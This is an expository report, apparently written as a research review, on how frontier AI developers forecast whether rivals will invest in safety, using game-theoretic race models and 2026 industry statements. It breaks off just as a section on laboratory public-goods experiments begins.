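# Forecasting whether rival AI developers will invest in safety, and the beliefs behind conditional cooperation

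## What it means to forecast a rival's safety behaviour

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models among the most capable of their time. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and a company that spends extra months making a model safe gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Some have still said they would accept slower or safer development if their rivals did the same. When one of these companies decides whether to delay a model, it has to guess whether its rivals will delay theirs.

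The forecast is about safety behaviour, meaning what a developer observably does to reduce risk: testing, building safeguards, putting staff and computing power into safety work, and delaying or pausing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave a similar list in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. They counted a company as cooperating in an AI race if it keeps up an acceptable level of such work, and as defecting if it lets that level slip to gain speed. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

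### Who forecasts, and what they can see

Rival firms have the most direct use for these forecasts, but employees, governments and outside analysts make them too. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no single company can afford to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Governments guess at what developers and governments abroad will do, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear lagging behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026 Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, discussed in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

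Outsiders can observe some kinds of safety behaviour far more easily than others. A release date is public on the day a model goes on sale. Spending on safety is visible only if the company reports it, and the company decides what to count, including how to classify the large amount of engineering work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Delays are partly observable, because outsiders see when a model is released but have to take the developer's word for when it would otherwise have been released.

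Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objected that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. It conceded that Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concluded that the company probably did move something. A forecaster can reasonably give more weight to a statement that carries this legal risk than to an essay or a post.

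In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asked every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If competitors could see the evaluators' findings, they could look up some of what they now have to forecast.

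American competition law makes it risky for developers to sign an agreement instead of forecasting each other's behaviour. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that a court could treat a joint pause as competitors restricting output, which is ordinarily illegal whatever the motive. The terms needed to make a pause hold (commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) would also prove that an agreement existed. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) mentioned a lawsuit in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal deal to slow down. So each developer relies mostly on public signals about the others.

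### Conditional cooperation and the things that resemble it

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a shared good, here safety, to the extent that one expects or sees others contribute. Anthropic took this position in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* stressed that this fell short of a unilateral pledge.

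A safety step is unconditional if a developer takes it whatever its rivals do. To predict it, a forecaster needs to know only that developer's own values and constraints. Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators was unconditional, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone.

Imitation is harder to distinguish from conditional cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided the matter, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his own company's influence, without figures. If it is right, a developer that copies a safety practice to win recruits has a reason to keep it even if all its rivals drop theirs, since it would then stand out more. A conditional cooperator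 would drop the practice too. An observer who sees one company follow another cannot tell whether the second is competing for recruits or cooperating conditionally, so a record of developers copying one another is weak evidence of conditional cooperation.

Forecasting a rival's compliance with law does not require judging its goodwill. If a statute obliges every developer to test its models, the forecast depends on whether the regulator will catch a company that does not, and on the penalty. In June 2026, OpenAI argued for government rules, saying that democratic governments and not "private companies acting alone" must ultimately set them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. The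 categories also overlap, since a company that would slow down only if others did has a good reason to lobby for a law that makes them slow down.

### Three beliefs about a rival

A developer that makes its conduct depend on what others do needs three separate beliefs, and it can be right about one and wrong about another.

Forecasting a rival's safety behaviour partly means estimating what the rival can do. In an NPR report carried by WKAR, David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a leader's closest competitor is that far behind, a six-week delay costs the leader some revenue but leaves its lead mostly intact, whereas the same delay puts a level competitor in first place. Askell and colleagues argued more generally that the problem is worse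 when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain from a rival's restraint.

Forecasting a rival's safety behaviour means estimating the probability that the rival will act safely. This can't be inferred from capability, since a company able to overtake may choose to hold back, or from good intentions alone. Askell and colleagues noted that a firm can underinvest in safety because it fails to foresee the consequences, without deciding to defect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

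The last is a second-order belief, a belief about what the rival expects of us. It matters because the rival may also be a conditional cooperator, whose choice depends on its own forecast of ours. Askell and colleagues wrote the two sides' forecasts as *p* and *q*. They concluded that a company can raise its rival's forecast by credibly showing that it intends to cooperate, which makes the rival safer to trust. Doubt about the company's intentions has the opposite effect, lowering the rival's forecast and making the rival riskier to trust.

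### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How much forecasts of rivals' safety behaviour matter for a developer's choice depends on what it would do if it were certain its rivals were being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint safety to a joint race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to invest in safety if the other does and to race if the other races.

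Journalists usually describe the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called it a classic one because everyone may be safer if all developers slow together, while any developer that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The difference is that a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would still rather race if it knew its rivals had slowed, whereas a developer in an assurance game would rather slow too. The risk of slowing alone therefore doesn't show which game the developers are in. Anthropic's conditional statement, taken at face value, means that the company has the preferences of an assurance game. But a company with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma could issue the same statement without giving anything up, expecting that its rivals would never call on it to act.

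The difference becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a developer faces one rival, each of them either acts safely or cuts safety, they choose once and at the same time, and the developer values the four outcomes like this (the numbers are invented, and only the gaps between them matter):

| | Rival acts safely | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts safely | 4 | 0 |
| Developer cuts safety | 3 | 2 |

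This is an assurance game because each developer does best by matching its rival, getting 4 rather than 3 if the rival acts safely and 2 rather than 0 if the rival cuts safety. Let *p* be the probability that the rival acts safely. Acting safely is then worth 4*p* on average, and cutting safety is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Acting safely is at least as good as cutting safety when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

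That figure is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of a rival acting safely at which acting safely is the developer's best choice. In the table, a developer that acts safely scores 2 points less than it would by racing if the rival is careless, and 1 point more if the rival is careful. The possible loss is twice the possible gain, so the developer needs odds of at least two to one that the rival will be careful, which is a probability of 2/3.

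Now change the 3 to a 5, so that cutting safety while the rival is careful becomes the best outcome of all. Cutting safety is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* at every probability from 0 to 1. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no forecast about the rival, however favourable, makes safety the better choice. (Repeated dealings can change this, because a company that expects to meet the same rivals again has something to lose by cheating them.)

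Two forecasts on the same side of the threshold lead to the same action. With the numbers in the table, a developer that sees a 20% chance of its rival investing in safety and one that sees a 50% chance both cut safety. Raising the estimate from 60% to 70% reverses the decision. Accuracy matters most for a developer whose belief is close to its threshold.

Second-order beliefs can make cooperation fail even when both companies judge each other's values correctly. Suppose both have the preferences in the table and each knows this about the other, but the first believes that the second gives it only an even chance of acting safely. Since one half is below the 2/3 threshold, the first company expects the second to cut safety, and so cuts safety itself. If the second reasons the same way, both get 2 instead of the 4 they wanted.

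Payoffs can change as well as beliefs. Askell and colleagues listed five things that favour cooperation. One is greater trust, which raises *p*. The other four are changes to the payoffs: a better result from joint safety, a smaller loss from being safe alone, a smaller gain from cutting safety alone, and a worse result when everybody cuts it. In the table, a one-point change in any of these payoffs lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Legal liability for accidents mainly reduces the gain from cutting safety alone, and a comfortable lead reduces the loss from being safe alone.

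Beliefs about danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. TIME's *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay from 2023, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, where one person's sprint can drown everybody. We can add this shared danger to the prisoner's dilemma above by subtracting 3 points from each outcome in which at least one company cuts safety. Cutting safety alone then yields 2, being safe alone yields −3, joint recklessness yields −1, and joint safety still yields 4. This is an assurance game with a threshold of 1/2. Two executives who agree entirely about their rivals can therefore disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks cutting safety is less dangerous.

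How far ahead a company looks when counting its gains has a similar effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simulated race in which unsafe development brings larger gains in every round, whatever the opponent does, but each unsafe choice raises the chance of losing everything at the end. A player who considered only the current round would see no reason to be safe.

This makes it hard to infer developers' beliefs from their actions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead argued that this was because none could be confident the others would follow, which in these terms means that *p* was below the threshold. Amodei argued that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones,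 so the extra time would have been of little use. On his account joint safety was worth less, and developers might have declined the pause even with full confidence in one another.

### Predicting a rate and predicting a developer

A forecast of safety behaviour may give an aggregate rate, which is the share of a group that will act in a given way, or an individual prediction about one named member of the group. Someone who can forecast the rate accurately may still be unable to predict what a particular member will do.

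If three of four developers will delay their next model and the fourth will not, a forecaster who gives each a 75% chance of delaying gets the overall rate exactly right. So does a forecaster who correctly predicts what each developer will do. But the first forecast would mislead a company whose closest competitor is the fourth developer, because 75% is above the threshold of 2/3 and would lead the company to trust a rival that is going to race.

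Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how companies plan to manage risks from more capable models. A forecaster can fairly expect most large developers to have one next year, but the count is a much weaker guide to whether a particular company will hold back a particular model when its framework calls for that. Statements of support have the same limit. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Because all four did so, their endorsements don't help a forecaster tell them apart.

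Predictions about a specific developer can be hard to check. Anthropic promised to pause, but only if its rivals verifiably did too. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of the industry, said the company was talking up an option it did not "actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Until its rivals pause, Anthropic's failure to do so is equally consistent with his prediction and with a sincere offer.

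### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal models show which beliefs would make safety worthwhile given certain payoffs, but they cannot supply the payoffs, and nobody has measured them for a real developer. Laboratory experiments measure how people respond to one another, but the people are mostly students or online participants playing for modest sums. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants play rival AI developers, and found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. That result came from exploratory analysis, after the data had supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. The participants also had no board, shareholders or safety staff to answer to.

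Prediction studies test whether people can foresee what others will do, usually in settings where researchers can observe every individual's outcome. Surveys and field experiments with ordinary firms are more relevant because managers act on beliefs about real competitors, though those beliefs are seldom about safety. Public forecasts about named AI developers cover the right companies, but they depend on someone having written a question precise enough to settle.

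Developers' own documents and their conduct in 2026 are the most direct evidence on this question. This evidence is limited, comes from a handful of companies that watch one another closely, and is mostly self-reported where it concerns safety work.

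## Formal models: when expectations about rivals lead to safety or to racing

### When the same developers meet again

Repetition can make trust worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, and frontier developers face the same rivals repeatedly because they keep releasing new models. Suppose two developers face the payoffs below with each generation of models. The numbers are again invented, and each is the payoff to the developer named on the left.

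| | Rival acts safely | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts safely | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cuts safety | 4 | 1 |

After each round, the race continues with probability 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. Each developer follows one of two plans. A copier acts safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous choice. An always-cutter cuts safety every round.

Two copiers each earn 3 points a round over five expected rounds, or 15. An always-cutter paired with a copier earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected rounds after that, or 8, while the copier earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 4. Two always-cutters each earn 1 point a round, or 5.

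Let *q* be the probability that the rival is a copier. Copying is then worth 15*q* + 4(1 − *q*) and always cutting is worth 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*). Copying is at least as good when 7*q* ≥ 1 − *q*, or *q* ≥ 1/8. The threshold is this low because copying earns 7 points more than always cutting against a copier and only 1 point less against an always-cutter.

If the race continues with probability 0.5 after each round, a developer can expect only two rounds. Two copiers then earn 6 each, and two always-cutters earn 2 each. When an always-cutter meets a copier, the always-cutter earns 5 and the copier earns 1. The possible gain from copying has shrunk to 1 point while the possible loss is still 1 point, so the threshold is 1/2. For any continuation probability *d*, these payoffs give a threshold of (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). The threshold reaches 1 when *d* is one third, and for any smaller *d* copying is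 not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to copy too.

So a developer's forecast of how long the race will last matters as much as its forecast of its rival. The developer now needs to predict whether the rival would respond to restraint with restraint, and a single safe or unsafe act provides little evidence of that.

Askell and colleagues' five factors all enter this calculation, with trust as *q* and the other four as the payoffs. For example, if liability for accidents lowers the reward from 4 to 3 for a developer that cuts safety while its rival does not, the threshold for *q* in the shorter race falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

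The calculation assumes that each developer correctly observes what the other did. If one copier mistakes its rival's safe conduct for cutting safety, it retaliates, the rival responds in kind, and the two take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2 points a round instead of 3. Such mistakes are likely with safety spending, which outsiders can hardly see.

Han and co-authors reached a related result with an evolutionary model of an AI race. Each developer follows a fixed plan (always safe, always unsafe, or copying the rival) instead of calculating what to do. Developers imitate the plans that earn more, so those plans spread through the population. Copying the rival works only when the prize is far off. When the prize is close, a copier can lose the race by playing one safe round against an unsafe rival, and too few rounds remain for the gains from mutual restraint to make up for that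 loss. Researchers have since fitted a model with four strategies to the choices of experimental players.

### When it is dangerous to know how capable a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known argument that safety can get worse as developers learn more about each other. Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a preliminary draft, sets out the 2016 model and then loosens its assumptions.

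Each team starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

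Suppose two teams are at full enmity and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3. If each team knows only its own capability, the draft's formulas imply that it chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, again up to 1, and the other team chooses a safety level of 0.

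Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If these are private, both teams are strong enough to choose full safety, and there is no disaster. If they are public, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster to 90%. Public information helps when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.2, the leader runs a 25% risk if it can't see its rival's capability and no risk if it can. Averaged over every possible pair, the risk is about 15% with private information and about 30% with public information.

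This result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with even the smallest performance lead always wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck through a parameter called decisiveness. Under the formula in an earlier draft of the paper, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 20. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is the extreme case in which the leading team always wins.

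Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. In the draft's simulations, revealing capabilities did more harm than good only when decisiveness was high. When races are less decisive, cutting corners helps a team less, so among teams that know their rivals' capabilities, only those in a close race still find it worthwhile. A team that can't see its rival's capabilities doesn't learn that it is far ahead or far behind, so it keeps taking risks.

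Whether a frontier developer should want its rivals' capabilities made public therefore depends partly on how AI progress works. The draft suggested that races are more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers don't know which algorithms will succeed.

The draft also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, the overall risk rises, partly because weaker teams cut more corners and partly because each team can rely on the others' safety work. The teams still choose only once, however, and cannot respond to each other's choices. A team that learns its rival is close behind can cut its own safety in response, but neither team can offer to slow down if the other does.

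### More rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of developing AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

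In their model, firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, and above that number they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained why they still race in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, and a firm that takes part might win. A company's participation therefore doesn't show that it thinks the race is worth running. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

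In a model described by the University of Chicago, when a firm convinces its competitors that it is committed to a slower and safer course, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This depends on the commitment being believable, and the model doesn't include a way to make it so. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that this helps explain why companies ask for regulation, since a common rule frees each of them from the pressure to keep up.

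Having more rivals also makes it harder for a developer to be confident enough that all of them will be careful. Suppose that one reckless rival is enough to spoil the benefit of restraint, so a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that every rival will be careful. If rivals decide independently, the developer needs 67% confidence in a single rival, 87% in each of three, or 92% in each of five. Real rivals watch one another, so their choices are not independent. If they are all conditional cooperators, one company's restraint or defection makes the next company more likely to do the same.

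### Two firms, a moving safety threshold and a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh released *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, shortly after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. They ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, the firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) or of institutional preparedness, advances on its own at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face an ongoing danger of a disaster that would permanently end their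 profits, and this danger may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. If both advance together, both firms' profits grow at α − β.

"Racing" means always running at full speed. "Pacing" means that firms that are level at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to hold back while the other runs at full speed to catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage.

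Suppose that α − β is 0.3, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.4, safety advances at speed 0.5, and the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant *h*. Two firms start level at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and are worth 1/(0.4 − 0.15) = 4 times current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.3 but they face the hazard throughout, so the profits are worth 1/(0.4 − 0.3 + *h*) = 1/(0.1 + *h*) times current profit. The two values are equal when *h* is 0.15. If the unit of time is a year, that is about a 14% chance of disaster in each year spent above the threshold.

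Above 0.15, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. As in a prisoner's dilemma, that shared preference doesn't make pacing an equilibrium, which requires that neither firm could gain by abandoning it alone. Fudenberg and Koh proved that pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety, and that racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α.

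In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the same as the point of joint preference, because a firm that breaks away and races can guarantee itself at least what joint racing would give it, whatever its rival does. So pacing has to be better than joint racing for both firms, and when it is, the prospect of the rival racing too is enough to deter a breakaway. The upper cutoff depends on α itself, and is 0.25 if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2.

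| Hazard rate | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

Beliefs about the rival decide the outcome only between the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.20, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race, although both would earn more if both paced. The width of this region is (1 − *g*)β, or 0.1 here, so it grows with β, the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's own profits. If α were 1 and β 0.7, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing at hazards of 0.15 and above, but mutual racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.5.

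Racing can persist even when it is worse for both firms, because the danger comes from the more capable one. If two firms are level and only one slows down, it loses ground and the danger doesn't fall. A firm with a lead controls the frontier, so it avoids the hazard while it paces at the threshold, though it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. Once the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even if it is certain that its rival will not.

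One of the paper's illustrations shows how much the leader's forecast matters between the cutoffs. A leader that stands on the safety threshold, slightly ahead, waits for its rival to catch up. If the rival will then pace too, the wait buys permanent safety. If the rival will race throughout, the wait buys a short safe spell and costs the lead. In that case waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The difference is under 2%, so a firm that is fairly sure its rival will race loses very little by testing the point. (The paper's firms don't hold such partial beliefs, so this is an inference from its numbers.)

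Faster safety research favours pacing. If the safety threshold moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.06 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.20 would rule racing out. Progress in safety research can therefore substitute for trust. The model takes the speed of safety research as fixed, however, so its firms can't increase it. Real developers choose how much safety research to do, and a firm might rely on its rivals to do it.

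Timing also matters, because firms already far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time, in danger throughout, before safety caught up. With a hazard of 0.20 in the example, two equally advanced firms will pause only if they are less than 0.28 units above the threshold. At full speed they reach that point in about seven months, again taking the unit of time to be a year. After that they keep racing, even though their preferences have not changed. A developer that delays cooperation until the danger is obvious may therefore be too late.

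### Hidden progress

Rivals see each other's released models, but companies keep much of their most advanced work internal for a time. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals see nothing until deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore goes undetected for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which it keeps.

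Firms race at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can pace at any lag if it is above the upper cutoff. In between, they can pace only up to a maximum lag. In the example, this is about two and a half years at a hazard of 0.20, but only five months at 0.16, just above the lower cutoff. The maximum is shorter at the lower hazard because the firms gain less from pacing together, so each must be able to detect the other's cheating sooner.

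The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model, publicity can be harmful because a firm that sees a close rival can only respond by cutting its own safety. In the later model, firms move repeatedly and can punish a rival that stops cooperating, so information about a rival's capability also helps them judge how it has behaved. The later model fits AI developers better if they can change course after seeing what a rival has done, but they may not be able to within one long training run.

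Other assumptions favour pacing. The model has only two firms, with the same profit function, and both know exactly where the threshold lies and how dangerous it is to be above it. The assumption that firms care only about profit makes pacing harder, since executives who minded the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

### Doubts about the rival

Firms in that paper know that their rival is rational and shares their values. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, drops this assumption. In its model, each firm advances at a constant speed until it permanently stops. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they can keep earning from what they have built.

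When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, competition pushes them no further than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm can stop there without any promise from its rival, because it knows the rival will see this, have no reason to continue alone, and stop too.

If the news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a random delay, the firm falls behind in the meantime while the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because no firm finds it worthwhile to stop first. In the paper's illustration, the limit is an average delay of 15 units of time. The limit is this long only because the race is so dangerous. The hazard rate is 1, so two racing firms would expect disaster after about one unit.

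When news travels faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though not at once. Each firm would rather stop second, because the second keeps the small lead it gains before it learns that the first has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to give in even though waiting harms both. The war is short if news travels fast, because a shorter delay leaves less to gain from holding out. On average, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

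The paper then adds distrust by assuming each firm believes there is some probability that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop. A real competitor might behave this way because it thinks the danger is imaginary or because a government insists that it continue. With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of two units, its formulas give two thresholds for the probability that the rival is rational.

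Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. Between about 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which neither ever stops. Neither firm will stop first, but each will stop if it is confident that a rational rival is stopping at the same moment. Above 17%, a firm does better by stopping first if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep racing, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. If each firm gives the other an even chance of being rational, that probability is under 5%.

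These thresholds are far below the two-thirds of a typical assurance game because the numbers used make racing close to suicidal. If the hazard were milder, firms would need more trust in their rivals to choose safety. The paper also assumes that firms agree on the size of the danger, and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous would not be persuaded by this reasoning.

Faster monitoring can do harm here. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can still stop together when the average delay is three units. With a delay of one unit, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When news arrives sooner, a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, but if both firms plan to do that, neither stops. With a delay of half a unit, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile, and cooperation becomes possible again.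 So an evaluation scheme that reports quickly, but not quickly enough, could leave very distrustful firms worse off than a slow one.

Fudenberg and Koh pointed out that the results depend on danger ending when development stops. If crossing some level of capability left a permanent background risk, stopping would no longer make firms safe, and a higher level of risk would lengthen the race because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect. The ceiling also depends on stops being permanent. If a firm can start again, its threat to do so can support either a longer race or an earlier stop. Since any real pause can end, the definite ceiling is probably the result that applies least well outside the model.

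### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argued that the race is not the prisoner's dilemma it is usually called if the danger is large enough. In the post's model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If neither builds, each scores 0. If only one builds and keeps control of its AI, it wins a prize *W* and the other side loses the same amount. If it loses control, both sides suffer a doom payoff *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first.

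Building alone is worth (1 − *x*)*W* − *x*|*D*|, where *x* is the probability of losing control, *W* is the value of winning, and |*D*| is the size of the loss. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this is positive and a stag hunt, or assurance game, if it is negative. The threshold is *x* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), which is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be feasible.

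The algebra is sound, but the belief threshold is more useful to a developer than the name of the game. Under the post's assumptions, holding off is the better choice when the probability that the rival holds off is at least (1 − *x*)*W*/(*x*|*D*|), where *x* is the chance of losing control, *W* is the value of winning and |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the chance of losing control at 11% needs to be 90% sure that its rival will hold off. At 15% it needs to be 63% sure, and at 20% it needs to be 44% sure. So just past the point where the game becomes a stag hunt, holding off is the better choice only if the developer is nearly certain that its rival will do the same. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

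The post was answering Hunter Ash, who had argued that a side that holds off while its rival builds in secret is lost, so agreement makes no sense unless doom is considerably more likely than not. The post replies that making a loss worse never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is right, and Ash is wrong about the type of game, because a developer whose rival holds off runs no risk of losing the race. But Ash has a point about how much trust is needed, because the worse losing is, the surer a developer must be that its rival will hold off. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the developer with a 20% estimate needs to be 62% sure instead of 44%.

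The assumption most likely to fail is that every developer has the same chance of losing control. Companies tend to think they are more careful than their competitors. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts its own chance of losing control at 5% expects to gain by building alone, and for that developer the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. The same developer can sincerely tell the public that the industry as a whole runs a risk of 10% or more. A company's published estimate of the danger is therefore weak evidence about which game it thinks it is playing.

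The value of the prize is also open to dispute. A commenter on the post noted that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which pushes the switching point up towards 50% or beyond. The post's author noted in the comments that the opposite can happen if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause doom. Each side would then prefer to hold off even if the other built, provided the chance of disaster was high enough.

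The choice between building and not building is also starker than the one frontier developers usually face, which is how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers the choice of speed, where the answer depends on the hazard. When the hazard is low, both firms earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma between themselves, whatever the rest of society thinks of the risk. In the middle region, they are in an assurance game if each can see the other's progress promptly. If the lag is too long, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both still prefer joint pacing but neither can rely on it. Greater secrecy can therefore move the same two firms from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger is unchanged.

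Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The question assumed certainty about rivals, so the answers are evidence of whether the two men prefer joint restraint, but not of how sure each would have to be that the others would pause before he paused himself.

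## Laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation

For more than two decades, economists have asked volunteers questions like the one Hassabis answered, with money depending on the answers. Volunteers say how they would respond to each level of restraint the others might show. Their answers reveal how a person responds to what others do, separately from what that person expects others to do. An ordinary choice reflects both, which is why developers' refusal to pause in 2023 is hard to interpret.

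### The public goods game and the strategy method

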